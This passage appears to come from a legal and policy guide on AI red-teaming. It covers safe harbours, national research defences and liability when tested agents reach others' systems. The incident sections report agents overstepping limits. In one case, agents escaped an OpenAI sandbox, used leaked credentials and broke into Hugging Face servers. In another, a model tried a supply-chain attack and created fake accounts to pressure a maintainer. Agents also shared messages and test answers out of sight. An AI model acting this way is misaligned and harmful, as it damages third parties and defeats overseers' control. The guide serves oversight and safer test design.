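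The U.S. Copyright Office published its proposals for the next rulemaking on 28 October 2026, sorting the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters and neutral commenters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents until 22 February 2027, and those replying until 22 March 2027. The deadline for new petitions passed on 24 August 2026, so an institution that wants AI research covered should check whether any of the ten classes includes it. If none does, the next chance for a new exemption will probably come with the rules that take effect in 2030.

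The security research exemption looks likely to be renewed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which met serious opposition. A renewed exemption would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Whom each protection binds

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, or to treat a mere breach of a public website's terms of service as a federal crime. The policy is valuable because it covers testers whom no company has invited, but a defendant cannot enforce it in court, and a later attorney general can withdraw it. It also does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing.

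The policy also may not cover all AI testing. It defines good-faith research as testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability". A prompt that makes a chatbot release another customer's records clearly exposes a security flaw, but a test of whether the chatbot gives worse financial advice to women may not. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, told CyberScoop that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

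A company's safe harbour binds only that company, and the protection it gives depends on its wording. GitHub declares research under its policy "authorized" under both the CFAA and the DMCA. That goes further than a promise not to sue, because a prosecutor who must prove unauthorised access would have to overcome the owner's statement that the access was authorised. IBM also treats compliant research as authorised, waives any conflicting terms of service, and promises to make the authorisation known if someone else sues the researcher.

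Anthropic's bug bounty policy offers narrower protection. The company promises not to pursue legal action if a researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the rules, "in our sole determination". The safe harbour does not declare the research authorised or waive the usage policy. Researchers must also comply with all applicable laws, which makes the promise circular for anyone worried about computer misuse law, because unlawful access breaks one of its conditions. The policy does presume that researchers who follow its guidelines are acting in good faith, and later changes to it do not affect flaws already reported.

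Legislation gives the firmest protection, although only against the kinds of liability it mentions and only where that legislation applies.

| Protection | Whom it binds | Who can still act against the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy of 2022 | Federal prosecutors, until the department changes it | State and foreign prosecutors, and companies |
| A company's safe harbour | That company | Prosecutors, the company's suppliers, and people whose data the tester reached |
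| A section 1201 exemption | Courts deciding claims about circumvention | Anyone relying on contract or computer misuse law |
| A national research defence | That country's criminal courts | Foreign prosecutors, and companies enforcing contracts |

None of these entitles a tester to keep an account.

### HackerOne's AI safe harbour

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard promise that its customers can adopt for AI testing. Its 2022 "Gold Standard" promise covers ordinary security research on websites, software and similar systems.

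A company that adopts HackerOne's terms mainly commits to recognising good-faith AI research as authorised. It also agrees not to take legal action. HackerOne lists the subjects of this research as model behaviour, unintended output, ways round safety measures, and robustness. This directly addresses Cohen's complaint about the Justice Department's policy, because a tester no longer has to show that a biased answer is a security flaw.

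A third commitment is a "limited" exemption from restrictive terms of service. Without it, the company's terms would ban a test that the company had authorised in another document. But people could disagree about what "limited" covers, and the announcement does not promise to keep a tester's account open. A tester who depends on continued access should ask for a written assurance of it.

The company also promises to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. This could mean a letter confirming the authorisation, as it does at IBM. HackerOne's announcement does not mention paying legal bills or damages, so a tester can't assume the support covers them.

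The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the bank adopts it for its chatbot, the model developer, the cloud host and the payment supplier have promised testers nothing. A tester who sees the safe harbour badge on a deployer's page therefore has to find out who owns each system behind the product. Adoption also does not add any systems to the list of those open for testing.

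HackerOne also recommends that a company not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, which conflicts with Anthropic's "sole determination" clause. The two sides should try to agree and, failing that, look to common research practice. The guidance names no arbitrator, however, so a company and a researcher who cannot agree may still end up in court. HackerOne also recommends that researchers be protected without first having to accept special terms, and that the company not remove this protection retroactively.

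HackerOne turns on the older safe harbour by default for new programmes, but a customer must opt in to the AI version, which only HackerOne's staff can then turn off. The fields for both safe harbours are blank in the published record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy. This doesn't prove that Anthropic had refused them, so a tester should check the live programme page before relying on either.

### Portugal, the United Kingdom and Germany

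Portugal's criminal law includes a defence for security researchers who act without the system owner's prior consent. Decree-Law 125/2025, which took effect in April 2026, added Article 8-A to the country's Cybercrime Law. The article exempts certain acts of unauthorised access from punishment if the person was looking for vulnerabilities in order to improve security by disclosing them.

Under the article's strict conditions, the researcher must not have created the flaw and may not seek financial gain beyond normal professional pay. The work must go no further than necessary to find the flaw, and must not disrupt the service or damage data. The article excludes methods such as denial-of-service attacks, phishing and stealing passwords. The researcher must promptly tell the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, keep any data confidential, and delete it within ten days of the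 fix.

An academic who makes a Portuguese shop's chatbot reveal other people's orders could probably use this defence, but it would be harder to use for making the chatbot insult customers, because an insult is not obviously a vulnerability in an information system. The defence also applies only in Portugal, and many chatbots there send their messages to servers in other countries. Belgium has protected uninvited researchers since 2023, also on condition that they report what they find.

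The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no research defence. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was considering one. Testers cannot rely on such a defence until Parliament passes the planned reform, and the version under discussion in May 2026 was too narrow to cover most AI red-teaming.

In January 2024 a German court in Jülich fined a well-meaning contractor €3,000 after he used a password he had found in a company's software to look into its database, which exposed the details of many shoppers. He was fined even though he had reported the problem. Later that year the justice ministry drafted an amendment to section 202a of the Criminal Code, the offence of obtaining protected data. Access would no longer have counted as unauthorised if the researcher intended to find a flaw and report it to someone able to fix it, and if the access was necessary for that.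 The governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass the bill. The next coalition promised in its 2025 agreement to give security researchers legal certainty, but the agreement itself did not change the law. Unless the published code shows an amendment, it is safest for testers to assume that the old offence still applies.

### Do these rules deter good research?

Longpre and colleagues made the best-known case for a safe harbour in 2024. They proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Researchers would in turn protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. The promise not to suspend accounts matters because of the gap that Perlmutter identified, which is that changing copyright law does not restore a closed account, though a developer can.

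*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by a larger group led by Longpre, recommended standard forms for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to send a report to every company whose model may share the flaw. HackerOne cites the paper among the recommendations behind its AI safe harbour.

There is some evidence that outside researchers are deterred, but it is limited. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises the 2024 review of seven leading developers, none of which gave independent researchers comprehensive protection. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that less established researchers feared breaking the terms, losing their accounts and hurting their chances of a job at the same companies. Well-connected researchers could get permission through selective access programmes.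 *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that developers discourage this research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it.

This establishes that the rules were restrictive and that some researchers worried about them, but not how many tests people abandoned or how many serious flaws went unnoticed as a result. Abandoned tests are hard to count because people seldom report them. The signatures on an open letter are evidence of opinion, and the people most worried about their careers may have been the least likely to sign. Even so, some accounts had been suspended, which very likely influenced doctoral students whose theses depended on having one.

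Developers have a serious argument for vetting testers in advance. A request for nerve agent instructions looks the same in the logs whether it comes from a chemist testing the filter or someone trying to make the nerve agent. If users could avoid suspension by claiming to be researchers, malicious users would do so. A good-faith tester can also do harm by publishing a jailbreak that thousands of people then copy. Vetting avoids some of these problems and lets a developer restrict the most dangerous tests to an unreleased system and a known group of people.

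The argument for vetting outside testers is strongest for subjects such as weapons, where a successful test itself produces something dangerous. It is a much weaker reason to ban testing whether a chatbot treats people differently by race, because a fraudster gains nothing from the answer. A developer could let anyone test for bias, errors and privacy leaks, and require registration for weapons research. It could also judge testers by conduct it can check, such as whether they reported a flaw promptly and stopped once they had proved it, and spend less time guessing at their motives. Vetting also lets the developer choose its own critics, which is a drawback.

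### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the test ran under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models.

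Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of systems. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), the company said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that Anthropic also complained that Cathedral had not fully followed the bounty rules or disclosed everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had kept data access to an absolute minimum.

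Under the May 2026 policy, researchers must not exploit a flaw further than needed to prove it exists, and must avoid looking at or keeping data. The policy excuses inadvertent access if the researcher reports it. Opening a single salary record might be enough to prove a flaw. Accessing salaries, transcripts and Slack messages is harder to justify unless each came from a separate flaw, and the public accounts are not detailed enough to tell whether they did. It is also unclear what counts as "inadvertent" when agents may open files that nobody at Cathedral chose. The policy requires Anthropic's written confirmation before a researcher tells any third party about a flaw. The *Washington Post* reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. If Cathedral supplied the draft without that confirmation, it broke this rule too.

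Anthropic can promise not to sue over its own systems, but it cannot waive the rights of the companies that make and may host its business software. HackerOne's AI safe harbour would not have helped Cathedral either, because it protects research on AI systems and Cathedral used AI to attack ordinary ones. The Gold Standard promise fits better, and would have supported Cathedral on the point that Anthropic should not be the only judge of good faith when the finding embarrasses it.

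Advocates of a safe harbour can point out that the flaws were real and that somebody with worse intentions might have found them later. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post*. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic closed the access routes and disabled the affected software until the supplier had confirmed a fix.

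Developers can point to Cathedral's commercial interests. It sells security tools, and Tangermann reports that investors value it at $1.4 billion. HackerOne and the Justice Department define good-faith research as access "solely" for testing, investigating or fixing a flaw. Bug bounties pay people, so money alone cannot disqualify a tester, but a company that also wants publicity will have more trouble showing that its access was solely for those purposes. The employees whose pay the agents reached had not agreed to anything, and a promise from their employer would not have counted as their consent.

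The dispute is weak evidence about jailbreak research, since nobody at Cathedral needed to make Claude misbehave. It is more useful for deciding how to set up a bounty. A company can put a harmless marker file in each sensitive system and accept a copy of it as proof of entry, so that a tester has no reason to open a salary record. It can also list the suppliers that have agreed to testing and tell researchers to stop when they reach any other supplier.

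## Who is responsible if a tested agent reaches someone else's systems?

Cathedral sent its agents into Anthropic's systems on purpose. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company without any employee asking them to. Their main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By 24 August, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain agents.

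Nobody can sue or prosecute an agent, so liability falls on a person, an organisation or no one. According to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), it generally falls on the company and its people. It is harder to determine what knowledge or intent liability requires of those people.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did the rest with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do at their best.

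The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. They got out through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software, then used login credentials that strangers had left exposed online. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test.

The agents reached the systems of several parties that had not agreed to the test. At Hugging Face, they ran commands on 41 production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The credentials they found on 10 July alone came from 14 Hugging Face accounts. They also took over a program that a customer was running on the platform of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. On another service, which OpenAI does not name, the agents stored stolen material in a user's account.

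Sources differ on how many agents took part. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives about 1,200, while California's attorney general alleges "hundreds".

For liability, the dates matter more than the number of agents. In OpenAI's account, they run as follows:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
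| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 4–7 July | Agents overloaded an internal service that they had earlier taken control of. OpenAI took it offline, made fixes and resumed testing | Incident responders, although their leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages |
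| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate. It found credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly | The public |

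Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the decision of 27 June. The attorney general's complaint states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, but OpenAI's report partly credits its own alert on 19 July. In both versions, Hugging Face discovered the break-in first.

Outsiders have checked part of this account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for a total of six days (METR, 2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the week of the break-in. The lawsuits depend heavily on what OpenAI's staff knew before that week, and the public record of those earlier weeks still comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

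### The AI Security Institute's incident

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates advanced models, had an incident in the same month while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to plant malicious code in software that other people would download. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off. It says no harm resulted.

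When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. A reviewer should therefore not accept a written instruction to the agent ("do not touch real systems") as containment. The institute described how it had since tightened its evaluations, and what it still had to do, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which came out on 1 October.

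Responsibility is harder to assign in the British incident than in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI both built and ran its agents. In the British incident, Anthropic built the model, but the institute chose the task, the internet connection and the safeguards. An evaluator that controls those settings is the more obvious defendant, although the developer may also be held responsible for how the model behaves once its safeguards are off.

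### Who intended the break-in?

The CFAA punishes people who access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that the Justice Department tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant also knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face, and OpenAI says nobody at the company knew they had done so until a week later.

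Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reported that other legal experts expected any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden, since there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to hack other networks. More generally, hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, according to the summary of Sokhansanj (2026), *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*

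Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment containing a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". A court can ask what an employee intended, and can often hold the employer responsible for what the employee did on the job, but it has no settled way to do either with an agent. According to 葉, Ohm accepted that existing law makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable for an agent's hacking when no human intended a crime.

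Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, thinks this defence weakens as incidents accumulate. He told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim it did not know its agents might behave this way. After the second, third or fourth incident, he said, a company that lets it happen again is acting at least knowingly. Several such incidents had occurred by late September. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) lists four at Anthropic, others at Google, and two more at OpenAI, whose agents had taken over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers.

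Kajunju's argument conflates knowing about a risk with knowing that the harm will occur. A company that starts a hacking test in December 2026 knows that agents sometimes escape, but it doesn't know that its own agent will enter a particular stranger's server. Criminal lawyers usually call the first state of mind recklessness, which is not enough for the CFAA's access offences. Even section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers reckless damage, requires intentional access. The argument therefore probably fails as a reading of the current statute if the company sincerely believed its sandbox would contain the agent.

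The case for prosecution is much stronger if a tester sees that the agent is inside a stranger's system and lets the run continue, because the tester then knows about the access itself. The 27 June alert does not show such knowledge because, by OpenAI's account, responders saw misbehaviour inside OpenAI's own network. If the alert had shown a stolen Hugging Face password in use, a prosecutor would have viewed the decision to carry on very differently.

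British and EU law lead to a similar result. Both main British offences depend on knowing that the access or act is unauthorised, and a tester who sends an agent to break into a mock server has permission for that. The EU's 2013 directive requires intent. It also makes companies liable when poor supervision by a senior person allows "a person under its authority" to commit an offence for the company's benefit. That rule does not cover the Hugging Face incident, despite the resemblance, because an agent is not a person.

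### Negligence and foreseeable harm

Liability is easier to establish in civil law because negligence does not require intent. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, lawsuits would most likely depend on whether the laboratory failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and each new incident could make the next one easier to call foreseeable. Kajunju's point is stronger here because a warning can prove that a careful person would have prepared for a break-in, even if it does not prove that anyone knew about one.

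Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to leaving a tiger's cage unlocked when the owner doesn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knows it could. Nelson told Tucker he was not sure the models were tigers without locks, but he thought the comparison was a decent framework. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which did have a lock. A court would want to know whether the lock was good enough, and whether OpenAI should have kept using it after the compromise that responders found on 5 July.

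The obvious plaintiff is Hugging Face, the company the agents attacked, but Newsroom America reported in September that it has chosen not to sue, so no court has yet been asked to consider its losses. The cases that followed come from people and bodies less directly harmed, which has affected the law they rely on. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, notes that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

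### LASST's lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it broke section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's computer crime law. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed or "cause[d] to be accessed" Hugging Face's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", California's term for viruses and similar code.

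Section 502's wording about causing access helps LASST because it also covers a person who gets something else to access a computer, whereas the CFAA's main offence is about a person who accesses one. But the Californian offence still requires knowledge. LASST alleges that employees or officers met this requirement "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to the complaint as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). In American law, wilful blindness generally means that someone thought a fact highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation as being that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok and failed to rein them in.

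OpenAI's own timeline contains evidence both for and against this claim. Responders investigated each alert rather than avoiding the facts. But the company restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That concession is awkward for a defendant, but a missed signal is better evidence of carelessness than of knowledge.

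LASST also points to things that OpenAI's staff certainly did on purpose, alleging that they disabled the agents' cyber safeguards and gave them tasks that they could not solve in the intended way. OpenAI says it disabled the safeguards because they hide what a model can do. A court may be reluctant to treat disabling them as enough to prove knowledge of a later break-in, because almost every serious test of hacking ability would then put the tester at legal risk. The allegation about unsolvable tasks is more specific. OpenAI's report describes a training task in May that depended on files the agent could not reach. The company had not meant to set an impossible task, and the agent responded by looking for a way out.

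LASST relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, to counter the argument that the agents acted alone. When a plaintiff alleges that AI harmed them, the section bars a defendant who developed, modified or used that AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm".

The section rules out the defence that the agents acted by themselves, but defendants can still raise others, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI for negligence, for example, OpenAI could still have argued that no reasonable company would have predicted the escape. The plaintiff also still has to prove its case, so where a law such as section 502 requires knowledge, LASST has to show that a human had it.

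Another problem for LASST is that the agents did not break into its own systems. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to use this law. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident, and California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation's diverted staff time can sometimes count as such a loss. Section 1714.46 could also be harder to use when the agents broke into someone else's systems, since it refers to harm "to the plaintiff".

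LASST wants an injunction, a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers, or causing them to be accessed, without authorisation, and from unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Lotz he hoped such an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny; see also Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

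### The November complaints

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court in November. A public official does not have to show that the agents cost his office any money, so Bonta avoids LASST's main weakness. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one under the state's public nuisance law.

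The first claim is partly about OpenAI's public statements. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and failed to follow its own policies. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed his investigation by withholding details. If the statements about oversight were misleading, Bonta may not need to prove that anyone intended a break-in. An institution that publicly describes its test safeguards should check that its next test has them.

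Public nuisance is an old doctrine about conduct, such as blocking a road or fouling a river, that unreasonably interferes with rights the whole community shares. Bonta argues that everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer now bears the risk and cost of OpenAI's experiments. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", given the decision to use a flawed environment to test models known to be dangerous. The theory suits a risk spread over millions of people, but a judge could object that the agents entered particular private systems, whose owners have their own claims. Bonta asks the court to order an end to the practices and to impose civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law.

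OpenAI had already described the agents' actions in August as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation, and said it had designed the environment to be isolated. That is a better defense against a charge of deliberate hacking than against one of poor oversight.

Later in the autumn, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, seeking an injunction. Their complaint cites an Anthropic filing of 10 November that appeared "just this week". Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got round a paywall on vote counts in Georgia. LASST is among the plaintiffs' lawyers.

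Much of this complaint consists of the companies' own warnings about AI. The plaintiffs quote chief executives talking about the end of the world and allege that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. Such statements show that the companies took the general danger seriously, but they are poor evidence about a particular test. An alert log or an ignored email would be better evidence. The complaint also covers several companies, and a court's findings about OpenAI's sandbox will have little bearing on Google's.

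The plaintiffs still have to prove the allegations in all three complaints. A reviewer should check the San Francisco docket before relying on any of these theories, and should check which legal question any ruling decided. For example, a judge could dismiss LASST's case because the group had lost no money, without deciding anything about agents.

### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the CFAA to cover these cases. Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the same day that they had introduced it.

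The bill would create criminal and civil liability for both the operator of an agent and its developer. As 葉 describes it, an operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for conspiracy and attempt. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

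The second half of the legal test for developers would almost always be met in an evaluation of hacking ability, because a company that runs ExploitGym can hardly claim it had no reason to suspect that its model could hack. The dispute would be about whether the company's safeguards were reasonable, which is close to a negligence standard. The CFAA currently requires intent, so criminal penalties on that basis would be a large change.

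The operator's test is less clear, at least in this description, because the sentence combines knowledge and recklessness, which are different states of mind. The test matters most to evaluators such as the AI Security Institute, and to deployers such as the bank, because they run agents that someone else built. They should read the bill itself before drawing conclusions from a summary.

The senators' bill may have changed status since it was introduced, so an institution should check it before a test. Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because Congress is supposed to write such laws without regard to particular technologies. A separate proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make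 it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (7 October 2026). If Congress passed it, a company in Hugging Face's position might be more inclined to sue.

### What the reviewer should ask

Most of the legal theories depend on what the institution knew and what precautions it took. A reviewer can influence both before the test starts, but cannot settle how the CFAA will apply to agents.

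The reviewer should first ask whether the agent needs internet access. A test about breaking into a mock server usually doesn't require it, so the reviewer should ask for a run without any connection. The reviewer should also check any claim that the agent has no internet access, including whether anything the agent can reach can itself reach the internet. OpenAI's agents had no access by design and got out through a service next to them. If the test does need a live connection, the plan should list the permitted addresses and specify technical controls that block all others.

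The reviewer should also ask whether the agent can finish its task with what it has been given. A missing file or a broken link gives a persistent agent a reason to look elsewhere. Someone should try the task first and confirm that a legitimate solution exists, or tell the agent how to report that it is stuck.

A reviewer should want a named person on duty whenever the agents are working, including weekends, with alerts that go to someone who understands the test. The Hugging Face break-in began on a Saturday and ended on a Monday. It also helps to separate the safeguards that would spoil the measurement from those that would not. A monitor that only observes the agent can often stay on while the model's refusals are off, and OpenAI says the monitoring in its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. The review should record the reason for disabling each safeguard that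 the testers want to turn off.

The person watching the test needs the power to stop it and needs to know when to do so. Hanstock, a barrister who writes about penetration testing by agents, explains that human testers use trained judgement to decide when to stop following a lead, whereas an agent needs a coded rule. An agent also needs a rule for slowing down when the target is struggling under the load. For the bank's chatbot, the stop conditions in the written authorisation should work automatically, because an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reaches a manager. They could halt the run as soon as the agent uses a password that the testers did not supply. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge for themselves whether the activity was serious enough to stop the run.

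Stopping a test can take longer than people expect. OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym on 20 July but found another version from the same family of models still running, which it shut down on 29 July. An institution should keep a list of every running copy and rehearse the shutdown. After a stop, someone outside the testing team should decide whether to restart, and only once the engineers have rebuilt the environment, because agents can use material that earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model regained control of an internal service this way.

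The last job to assign is contacting the owners of any system the agent reaches. For four days after Hugging Face announced its intrusion, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. The plan should name a person with authority to call the owner and admit what has happened without waiting for a committee to meet. That person will need the agent's logs to tell the owner which accounts to lock and which passwords to change. Alston & Bird (2026) advise companies that use agents to keep records and practise their response plans, which could usefully include practising this call. If a test has a live connection, its traffic can carry the institution's name and a telephone number that somebody answers at weekends, so that an affected owner can reach the tester.

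## Which test material is illegal even if the system's owner agrees?

A signed authorisation from the owner of an AI system can satisfy computer misuse law, but the owner cannot waive other criminal laws against making, holding or passing on certain material. These laws protect people who have no part in the test, such as children and the general public. If a tester got an image generator to produce a sexual image of a child, the owner's authorisation would not be a defence.

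The tester may commit the offence as soon as the image exists. There may be a further offence each time the test log stores the image, a backup copies it or a colleague opens it to check the finding.

### Sexual images of children in US law

In 2002 the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* that Congress could not ban every computer-generated image of a fictional child, because nobody is abused in making one. Congress replied in 2003 with a narrower definition and a new offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which covers obscene images whether or not the child exists. The result for a tester depends on what the image shows:

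| What the image shows | Main federal offence | Is it a defence that no real child took part? |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a real child | Sections 2252 and 2252A | No |
| A real child's recognisable likeness in an invented sexual scene | Section 2252A | No |
| A photorealistic child who does not exist | Section 2252A, and section 1466A if obscene | Yes under 2252A, no under 1466A |
| A drawing or cartoon | Section 1466A if obscene | No |

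The third row is riskier for developers than it looks. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, many generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training data contained images of real children being abused. A prosecutor could argue that such a model's output was produced "using" those children, which, if accepted, would defeat the defence under section 2252A.

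Simple possession carries up to ten years in prison, and more in some cases. The statutes provide a narrow defense for someone who possessed fewer than three images, let nobody else see them, and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That defense might protect a tester who accidentally finds one image. It does not cover producing images, and a single request to a generator that returns four pictures at a time could put a tester over the limit.

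Federal law has no general exemption for safety testing. It protects online services that report abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, but that protection doesn't cover making new images. The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith research applies only to charges under the CFAA. A prosecutor would have little reason to charge a company that was honestly trying to fix its product, but the company would be relying on the judgement of both federal and state prosecutors.

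In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, because the Supreme Court had held in 1969 that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. The government appealed, so a reviewer should check the outcome. Even if the dismissal stands, it would probably not protect a company's red-teaming, because a company's servers are not a home and the judge left the charges of producing and distributing images in place.

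Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, wants Congress to create a safe harbour for companies that test their models for this material. In a January 2026 *New York Times* article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argued that current law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this deters companies from testing. She wrote the article after Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced sexualised images of people without their consent.

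In July 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim proposed the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would encourage developers to find and remove known abuse images from their training data. The bill does not cover testing whether a finished model will make new abuse images, which is what testers need permission to do. Reviewers should check whether Congress has passed this bill or taken up a broader one.

### The British scheme for authorised testers

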